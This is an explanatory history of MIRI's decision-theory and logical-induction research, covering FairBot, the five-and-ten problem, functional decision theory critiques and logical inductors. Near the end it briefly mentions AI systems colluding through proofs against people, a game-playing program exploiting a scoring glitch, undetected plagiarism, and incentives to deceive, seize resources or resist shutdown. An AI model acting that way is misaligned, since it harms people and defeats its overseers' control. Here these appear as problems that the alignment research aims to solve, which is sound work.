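Soares and Fallenstein thought designers could partly rely on an intelligent agent to improve its own way of making decisions, since it has reason to do so. Suppose somebody is about to copy an agent that follows causal decision theory and make it play against the copy. If the agent first rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too, and the agent will score 2 instead of 1, so it rewrites itself. Because an agent that follows causal decision theory would choose to stop following it, the theory is not reflectively stable.

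If the agent has already been copied, however, it treats the copy as separate. Rewriting itself would change only its own move, so it keeps its old rule and defects. A causal agent will therefore rewrite itself to take account of copies and predictions made after the rewrite, but will keep ignoring those made before it.

Someone could exploit this. Suppose a researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost him and a wealthy AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. A causal agent would pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. He would not release it against an agent that was sure to refuse. A causal agent that foresees the threat before anyone has its code will rewrite itself to refuse.

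Now suppose the researcher already has the agent's original code and is using it to predict what the agent will do. The agent believes that rewriting itself can no longer affect his prediction. If the virus is coming anyway, a rewrite that made it refuse would cost it an extra $50 million, so it leaves itself unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein calculated that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the improvement. The example requires a researcher who can predict an agent's later changes from its old code, which is a strong assumption, but it refutes the idea that self-improvement would by default lead to good decisions.

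Updateless decision theory, which LessWrong contributor Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this problem. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen at the start, whatever it later observes. It refuses to pay even after the researcher has released the virus, because agents with a policy of refusing seldom receive such threats. It also imagines changing its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs, including in the researcher's stolen copy. Yudkowsky independently reached this last idea in his 2010 paper.

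The idea was difficult to express mathematically. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even in another programming language. It would also have to work out how its choice bears on an opponent who does the same thing 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise.

### Programs that read each other's code

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, mathematicians worked on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code. In 1988, J. V. Howard had described a program for this game that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If two people submit this program, neither can score higher by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. But this one is fragile, because adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect.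 A program could try simulating its opponent instead, but if both players did this, neither simulation would finish.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do against each other, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev had already settled this question in an unpublished draft.

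1. If there is a proof of φ, FairBot will find it and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can establish this from FairBot's code, so it proves □φ → φ.
2. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves φ.
3. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem had prevented MIRI's self-modifying agents from trusting their successors' proofs. Here it produces cooperation, because FairBot's rule guarantees that a proof of φ would make φ true. The result holds even if the two FairBots use different programming languages and search for proofs in different formal theories, provided the theories share a suitable common core.

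FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a mistake and gave a facetious example. A person with a cold could see herself as playing a prisoner's dilemma against the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would repay the virus by infecting her friends.

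They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent will defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second proof uses a slightly stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this theory to cooperate with FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

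With the same payoffs as before, the program named in each row scores as follows:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the test involving DefectBot because a program that considered only how its opponent treats it could not tell FairBot from CooperateBot, since both would provably cooperate with it. PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in this table, but no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues described TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so defects against programs that sensibly defect against DefectBot. They cautioned that real agents do not exchange source code perfectly and that the proof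 searches might take impossibly long, so the theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible but not that it is practical.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. Critch's FairBot searches only for proofs shorter than k characters. If k is tiny, it finds nothing and defects. Most people expect it to defect against its copy even when k is huge, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two programs cooperate if k is large enough. The result also covers differently written programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough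 proof that the other will.

Other researchers have since built on this work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot and Löb's theorem to analyse AI agents whose behaviour depends on one another's policies.

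### The five-and-ten problem

Proofs also seemed to offer a way to define an agent's own logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein described an updateless agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy that passes. In the virus example, there is a proof that a policy of refusing leads to losing nothing, because the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too, but there is no such proof for a policy of paying. The agent therefore refuses without having to be told where its copies are.

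The method's weakness is that, in logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Suppose the procedure evaluates a program that always chooses "low" from the options "low", "medium" and "high". Peano arithmetic proves that the program never chooses "medium", so it also proves that if the program chose "medium", the best possible outcome would follow. The procedure may then recommend "medium", although "high" is better.

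The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can make this kind of mistake about itself. An agent that knows its own code and its world's code can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let φ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

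1. Suppose there is a proof of φ. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of φ is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
3. A proof of φ would therefore make φ true, and the agent's theory can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, φ is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

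No step in the proof is wrong. The agent rejects the $10 note because it has proved that taking it would be worthless, and that claim is true only because the agent rejects the note.

Going through the outcomes from best to worst avoids this problem. An agent that does so checks for the $10 outcome first, and would take the $5 at that step only if it could prove that this would give it $10, which a sound theory cannot prove. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in a 2014 report for MIRI that an agent of this kind, reasoning about itself, reliably picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. The method still misjudges other programs, and it needs certainty about a policy's outcome, which real agents seldom have.

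Probabilities do not solve the problem either. An agent that is certain to take the $5 gives the other choice a probability of zero, and conditional probabilities are undefined in that case. Soares and Fallenstein considered an agent that would take the better action only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. It would conclude that if it takes the better action, it must be damaged and would pay to have itself reset. Making an agent act at random now and then fails for similar reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that people find the problem easy because they can imagine putting a different agent in the same position. Imagining this already separates the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty.

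Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help with logical counterfactuals. MIRI's 2016 work on logical induction produced a much better theory of logical uncertainty, but it did not define logical counterfactuals.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares presented MIRI's approach to philosophers under a new name. An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" They argued that this one rule succeeds where each of the standard theories fails.

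In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is in them, and usually gets $1,000. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because agents who do so get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000.

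The smoking lesion problem reverses the advantage. A lesion makes people love smoking and nearly always gives them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A causal agent smokes and enjoys it, while an evidential agent gives it up because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an agent that takes one box and smokes. The predictor's model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to a sum. They called this link subjunctive dependence. The lesion does not compute that function, so a functional agent ignores its correlation with smoking. They supported the distinction by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. Before the prediction, it would commit to taking one box, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke.

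Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. A predictor could equally reward anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that would not make alphabetical choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that the alphabetical predictor rewards agents for how they decide. They called a problem fair if the predictor responds only to what agents will choose, as in Newcomb's problem, where any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

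In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein used a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him the next day, having already predicted where the man will be. An agent following causal decision theory that expects to stay concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that it should flee to Aleppo, but if it expects to flee, it concludes that it should stay. An agent following functional decision theory knows that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the cost of the journey. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in 2020.

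### The philosophers' objections

Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and that the editors had rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant point but did so unclearly, neglected earlier work, and criticised rival theories for things their supporters did not believe.

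Schwarz also thought functional decision theory was wrong. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay him $1, and you know you will never face this situation again. An agent following the theory refuses to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz called this insane, since the blackmail has already happened, though he admitted he could not prove it from premises that both sides accept.

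He also questioned whether agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but prefers a miserable life to never having existed. His father faced the same choice and probably followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it advises him to have them, and he follows it and is miserable.

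One reader replied that these cases are impossible if the predictions are perfect, because nobody would blackmail an agent who was sure to refuse, and that if the predictions are imperfect, such cases are rare and functional agents do better on average. Schwarz said he had meant imperfect predictors. He accepted that selfish functional agents often do better on average, but he thought a theory of rational choice should be judged by its results in each situation, however the situation came about. In the case of the man with children, Schwarz saw no statistical sense in which functional agents do better.

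His most damaging objection for MIRI's purposes concerned logical counterfactuals. When mathematicians assume something false to refute it, they accept everything that follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If functional agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that deciding to take both boxes would leave the opaque box both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares needed another way of reasoning about impossible cases, and had named this as their main open question. The five-and-ten problem shows that the difficulty is serious.

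William MacAskill made a similar complaint in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019). He pointed out that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A functional agent would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although the theory was appealing largely because it recommended taking one. He also doubted that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign before every positive answer, it may be computing something different, or its makers may use the sign to mean "plus".

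MacAskill's best-known example is a choice between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, has left a note explaining that she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. According to MacAskill, an agent following functional decision theory takes the left box and burns, because if its algorithm chose left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. He thought any acceptable theory must tell people who know exactly what each option will bring to take the best one.

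Abram Demski of MIRI, who had commented on a draft, replied that updateless decision theory has a clear standard of success, which is the expected utility of a policy before the agent learns which situation it is in. By this standard, always taking the right box costs $100 every time, while always taking the left box kills the agent once in a trillion trillion times. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless that death is as bad as losing $10²⁶. Demski thought that anyone who poses such a problem should say how people come to be in it and judge policies over the whole process.

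Another commenter noticed that the example does not say what the predictor's simulation of you sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, you can take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. An updateless agent would do the same, so the example would no longer count against the theory.

MacAskill and Demski were partly answering different questions. MacAskill suggested that causal decision theory could assess acts and characters separately, so defecting might be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He thought the best procedure to code into an AI would be messier than any of the three theories and would depend on the world and the machine's computing power. MIRI mainly cared about what to build, so the missing account of counterfactuals matters more to its programme than the dispute over whether it is rational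 to burn. Demski acknowledged this gap but said it was not unique to functional decision theory, since an evidential agent that can prove too much about its own actions also runs into problems.

Neither side has won many converts. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated agents following the three theories against one another and reported that functional agents did well. But the programmer of such a simulation must first decide which agents' choices depend on one another, which is the point in dispute. In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* renewed the case against the theory. It was written by a sympathiser of the rationalist movement around LessWrong, who reported that nearly all the similarly sympathetic philosophers he knew of complained about the movement's errors in philosophy, above all in decision theory.

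### What it has to do with safety

Even someone who accepts the theory may doubt that it makes AI safer. Schwarz thought that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. He would rather build a causal agent that cares about others, and so cooperates with its copy, or one too proud to submit to blackmail. Critch argued that such problems are not so rare for computers, because a program can easily read another program's code. AI developers also now run many copies of one model at once, so related choices have become common. However, nobody can prove theorems about what such a model will do.

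A better decision theory also helps an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are. Resistance to extortion is useful in an AI with good goals but makes one with bad goals harder to control. Two AI systems could use proofs to cooperate with each other in ways that harm people.

Critch gave a different reason for the research, to predict what such systems will do. He compared his simple games to the ones Thomas Schelling used when he began studying nuclear deterrence, and warned that classical game theory may badly misjudge how groups of programs that can read one another's code will behave. This reason holds even if nobody builds an agent that follows functional decision theory.

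## Logical uncertainty and logical induction, 2013 to 2016

MIRI hoped to build its account of logical counterfactuals on a broader theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a box with one input chute and two output chutes, containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball down one of the two outputs. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box cannot say where the ball will come out, and probability theory deals well with that kind of ignorance. Someone else may have the complete plans of the machine and still not know, because she does not have time to trace the ball through all the levers. Probability theory cannot represent her uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of every hypothesis she considers.

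The assumption follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is also true, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, she must be certain that it is false, by the same argument. She can never give φ a probability of 10 per cent, which is the sensible estimate before doing the calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

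MIRI thought that three of its other topics depended on a theory of logical uncertainty. An agent that models a world containing itself, or judges a more intelligent successor, can know how a system works without being able to deduce everything it will do. Logical counterfactuals require comparing impossible cases, and standard probability theory gives all of those a probability of zero.

### Probabilities for sentences

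Most researchers studied a restricted version of the problem, in which a reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language such as that of Peano arithmetic. This version still covers questions about machines and programs, because sentences in such a language can describe them. For example, one sentence is true exactly when the ball leaves the machine by a particular chute.

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined what it means for these probabilities to be coherent. A complete theory settles every sentence as true or false. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic is not complete, but logicians can extend it to a complete theory in many ways. Probabilities are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the complete and consistent theories so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the theories in which it is true. Suppose that A and B cannot both be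 true. If theories in which only A is true have a weight of 0.3 and those in which only B is true have 0.5, then A has a probability of 0.3, B has 0.5 and "A or B" has 0.8.

A real reasoner cannot check that a theory is consistent. It can assign true or false to each sentence, keep any assignment that looks consistent so far, and discard the assignment if it finds a contradiction. It still needs initial weights for these assignments, and how to choose good ones was one of the problems the 2014 agenda posed.

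In 2012 Abram Demski, who later joined MIRI, had proposed a way to assign probabilities to logical sentences. His method draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and adds each to a growing theory unless it contradicts what is already there. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the theory. A computer can approximate these probabilities better and better, and they are coherent in the limit. But this doesn't constrain the estimates along the way. If a slow program will print either 0 or 1, a reasoner could be certain of both outcomes until it had finished running the program, and then correct itself.

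Gaifman had also demanded that a reasoner become certain of a true general statement as it checks more and more cases. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a set of probabilities that meets this demand in 2013, but in the same year Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computer can approximate it. A coherent reasoner that met the demand for general statements of every complexity would end up giving probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. If a computer could approximate those probabilities, a formula of arithmetic could describe the computer's procedure and so define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Sawin and Demski showed that a weaker demand fails too. A computable reasoner that becomes certain of every true statement of the simplest general form, "for every x, such-and-such holds", must give probability 0 to some true statements of the form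 "for every x there is a y". Anyone designing a computable reasoner therefore had to give something up, and MIRI eventually gave up Gaifman's demand.

In 2015 Scott Garrabrant, who joined MIRI that year, and several co-authors studied the probabilities a reasoner gives to claims before it can settle them. They considered a series of numbers that soon grow too large for any computer to write out, and asked how likely the next one is to begin with a 1. Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many collections of numbers, suggests a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1 per cent. A reasoner passes their Benford test if its probabilities approach this figure before it can work out the digits. They found an algorithm that passes, and whose probabilities also approach the right frequency for any simple series of claims whose truth looks like the tosses of a biased coin. A computable reasoner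 could therefore learn a statistical pattern among claims that it had no time to check.

MIRI recalled that by the spring of 2016 its researchers had one algorithm that recognised patterns in what can be proved, such as that a program cannot print both 3 and 4, and another that recognised statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. To their surprise, the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Garrabrant was looking for a way to recognise both kinds of pattern when he came up with logical induction. MIRI (2016) wrote on the EA Forum that he had the idea on his walk to work.

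### A market in mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price for φ, written P_n(φ), and must buy or sell at that price. Each day, a slow process of deduction, such as mathematicians publishing checked proofs, adds to the known theorems.

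The reasoner faces traders. A trader is a program that, each day, looks at the prices so far and places orders. It is efficient if the time it takes to write its orders grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An order for s shares of φ is worth

s × (W(φ) − P_n(φ))

in a world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if it is false. Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. On any given day, many worlds are still compatible with the theorems published so far, and the trader's holdings may be worth more in some than in others. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all worlds that are plausible at the time, the value of its holdings never drops below some fixed floor but has no ceiling. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

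Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, every share it holds is worth $1, and it gains 50 cents a day forever. The market is exploitable, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

The digits of pi are a harder example. Suppose the nth digit in question is far too distant to calculate on day n, and the reasoner prices each claim "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader sells one share of each claim, collecting 20 cents and owing $1 if the digit turns out to be a 7. If about one in ten of the digits are 7s, then after 1,000 settled bets the trader has collected $200 and paid out about $100, and after 10,000 it is about $1,000 ahead.

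If the trader sold a share every day without waiting for results, its possible losses would be unbounded, because in one plausible world all of the unknown digits are 7s and it would lose 80 cents on every open bet. It therefore sells a new share only after the last bet is settled, which limits the amount at stake to 80 cents. The wait may be extremely long, but the definition sets no deadline. If the reasoner's price were 5 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by buying. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, in which case the price has to reflect that pattern.

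The rule builds on an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that rational beliefs protect a person from a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had asked for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by considering only bookmakers who can compute their bets efficiently. The idea was partly inspired by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that any account of logical uncertainty needs computational complexity theory.

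### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing one. Their algorithm begins by finding prices at which a single trader can gain almost nothing. It raises the price of a sentence if the trader would buy shares in it at the current price and lowers the price if the trader would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

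Brouwer's theorem applies only if a small change in price produces a small change in the traders' orders. A sentence could be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other would leave the algorithm with no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

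A computer cannot always find these prices exactly, so it searches through possible prices until it finds some that limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The trader can therefore never gain more than a dollar in total.

The algorithm then has to defeat every efficient trader at once. It goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit, ignoring the orders of any program that exceeds its limit. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its orders so that it cannot lose more than that in any plausible world. Finally, it combines the traders into one, giving trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, so the combined trader includes only finitely many traders on any day.

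Suppose trader 3 could exploit the market with a budget of $4. The merged trader would hold 1/128 of trader 3's position, and the budgets would limit its losses on all the others to $2, so its wealth would grow without limit. But the algorithm sets prices so that the merged trader can never gain more than a dollar. Trader 3 therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any other efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues compared the method with Solomonoff induction, which also combines a weighted list of every program. Solomonoff's programs predict the next observation, whereas the traders in logical induction bet on sentences, and a computer can carry out the whole logical induction procedure.

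### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 features that philosophers and logicians had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that formal versions of ten more followed. They saw this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument supports probability theory.

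Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property being proved did not hold. Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The price of every sentence must therefore converge. Similar arguments show that prices are coherent in the limit, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

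Demski's prior was already coherent in the limit. Logical induction added the ability to assign good probabilities faster than proofs can be found. If a program can quickly write down a list of theorems, one a day, whose proofs are extremely long, the probability that the reasoner assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proof would take to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to G. H. Hardy's reception of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced results with little proof. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one. Similarly, if a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner learns to give the three outcomes probabilities that add up to 1 long before it can tell which is right.

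A logical inductor is also well calibrated, in that 80 per cent of the claims it prices at about 80 cents will be true, provided that this proportion settles down. The proportion may not settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues described a series of claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where all the claims in a cluster depend on whether a single remote digit of pi is even. The right price for each claim is 50 cents, but a billion claims in a row might turn out to be true, and the reasoner would then look badly calibrated even though it had made no mistake.

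If the theory can neither prove nor refute a sentence, the price never settles at $0 or $1. If the price were heading for $0, a trader with a dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. It would collect any number of shares for its dollar, all of which would pay out in some plausible world. As a result, a logical inductor becomes confident that no particular search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will find one, but never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as Gaifman's demand would require.

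A logical inductor also learns to describe its own beliefs, and unlike the self-describing probability function of 2013, it can be computed. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. As n grows, that price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly,

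P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

The bar means "given that". If a reasoner that now doubts φ is told that it will one day be at least 95 per cent sure of φ, it will consider φ at least 95 per cent likely. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Given that its later self will price the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents" at 50 cents or more, the reasoner correctly concludes that the sentence is false.

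This self-trust theorem was the closest MIRI had come to a probabilistic way around the Löbian obstacle, which stops a formal theory from assuming that whatever it proves is true. But the theorem covers only a reasoner's trust in the beliefs of its later self, which follows the same procedure with more time and more theorems. MIRI's original problem was about a parent judging both the beliefs and the actions of a successor with a different design.

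### Where the guarantees stop

Nearly all these results describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if its prices on any finite number of days were replaced with zeros, so the criterion doesn't guarantee that the reasoner's beliefs are good on any particular date.

No better theorem can fully fix this. Suppose a computer could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which its price must be close to $1 if it is a theorem. The computer could then tell whether any sentence was a theorem by watching its price from that day on. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can do this for a theory that includes arithmetic. Good bounds may still be possible for some kinds of sentence, but no computable bound covers them all.

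The algorithm is also extremely slow. It examines every combination of true and false for the sentences its traders mention, and the number of combinations doubles with each new sentence. It also searches for suitable prices by trial and error. Garrabrant and colleagues described it as theoretically interesting but impractical. Another limitation is that the reasoner does not choose what to think about. An agent choosing a chess move needs good estimates for a few relevant claims before its time runs out, whereas a logical inductor works through everything its traders bet on.

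When MIRI announced logical induction in September 2016, it was "cautiously optimistic" that the work would improve its understanding of counterfactuals. But once a logical inductor learns that its own program will take the $5, the price of "the program takes the $10" approaches zero, and the five-and-ten problem returns. Before then, the market supplies conditional probabilities for the action the program won't take, but nothing in the criterion makes them the right guide to choosing. Garrabrant and colleagues included sensible answers to questions with impossible premises among their 17 desired features, but did not claim to have achieved this.

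MIRI also saw a use for logical uncertainty in value learning. Suppose that a machine is trying to learn what a chess player wants by watching her play, and she makes an unforced losing move. If the machine models her as an ideal reasoner, it will conclude that she wanted to lose. It could instead conclude that she made a mistake if it modeled her as someone who has not worked out the consequences of her beliefs. Such a model would address one of the agenda's three technical problems about values, how to model the operators, but MIRI only suggested this approach and had not built the model.

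### Two problems, maybe three

In a question-and-answer session in 2015, Soares had named five big open problems:

- reasoning well under logical uncertainty, given enough time;
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a utility function;
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- finding what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

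He said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of these problems within five years. A year later, answering questions put to MIRI, he said logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them. The first is clearly one of these. The self-trust theorem is relevant to the last. Given enough time, a logical inductor also learns from observations as well as Solomonoff's method does, which is relevant to the third problem, although the reasoner still stands outside the world it is learning about. The result did not help with the fourth, the diamond machine problem, which is the one most closely tied to specifying values.

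Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, said in the same session that MIRI's researchers had begun with a vague question about how to reason well in mathematics. They turned some of their ideas into exact requirements, proved that some combinations were possible and others were not, and then found a way to meet many of them together. She said MIRI wanted to do much more work of this kind and cared more about how to solve a problem in principle than about whether a method was fast. By that standard, the result mattered as a sign that a confusion had cleared up, even though nobody could use the algorithm.

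Logical induction is the best example of MIRI's method working as the 2014 agenda said it should. It had a clear question, a series of partial answers and an impossibility theorem that showed which demand to drop. The example supports the claim that such theory can make progress, but it does not show that designers of safe systems need the theory. Critch (2016), a coauthor, was careful on this point in seminar slides also titled *Logical Induction*. His ways forward included improving the theory, using it to ask new questions about alignment, and pursuing other approaches to alignment. He expected the other approaches to converge with this one to some extent, since they would eventually have to deal with logical uncertainty, explicitly or not.

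Outside opinion was divided. Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported that Aaronson thought the paper important and theoretically interesting, but that reviewers for Open Philanthropy had found the preliminary results unimpressive and its advisers doubted that the subject mattered much for safety. Aaronson is a leading authority on the theory of computation, but his own argument had helped to inspire the paper, and he praised it for its theoretical interest.

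Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) restated the criterion much more briefly in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the approach to choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions, such as whether to accept bets on remote digits of pi. Competing hypotheses recommend actions and predict the rewards for taking them. The agent keeps testing each hypothesis and follows those that deliver the predicted rewards. It learns to value an unpredictable bet at its average payoff, and it can play games against other agents of its kind. The work fills part of the gap between beliefs and decisions, though its guarantees, like those of logical induction, concern the long run.

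## The machine learning agenda and the outside reviews, 2016 to 2017

In May 2016 MIRI began a second research agenda, for the case in which ordinary machine learning leads to general intelligence. The 2014 agenda had made no assumption about when advanced AI would arrive or how it would work. Since then, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, had done so well that MIRI (2016) thought simple methods like it might prove very powerful. Jessica Taylor led the new work with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, and MIRI planned to divide its research time about equally between the two agendas. In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a MIRI researcher called the second agenda's premise relatively pessimistic, because it meant that little time might remain and that advanced systems might be hardly more principled than the deep learning of the day.

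*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, described two obstacles to alignment. Designers must choose the right objective function, the score a learning system tries to raise, and they must build systems that do no great harm when that function is slightly wrong. Better learning does not remove either obstacle. For example, a program rewarded for its video game score may play as its makers hoped until it is clever enough to find a glitch that yields more points.

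The paper proposes eight topics. The first three keep people involved in the system's decisions, and the other five are for systems that act on their own.

- Inductive ambiguity identification: the system notices when its examples do not settle a case. If it has seen Soviet tanks only in sunshine and American tanks only under cloud, it should ask about an American tank in sunshine.
- Robust human imitation: the system does what a trusted person would do, given time to think.
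- Informed oversight: the system helps people judge its work. A program that writes stories might plagiarise in ways its judge cannot detect, so it should also report its sources.
- Generalizable environmental goals: the goal concerns the world and not the system's sensors.
- Conservative concepts: a system that learns from examples of screwdrivers makes ordinary ones, and not minute ones that are cheaper.
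- Impact measures: a system that builds a house does not strip the neighbours' houses for materials.
- Mild optimization: the system stops when it has done the job well enough.
- Averting instrumental incentives: the system has no reason to deceive people, seize resources or resist shutdown.

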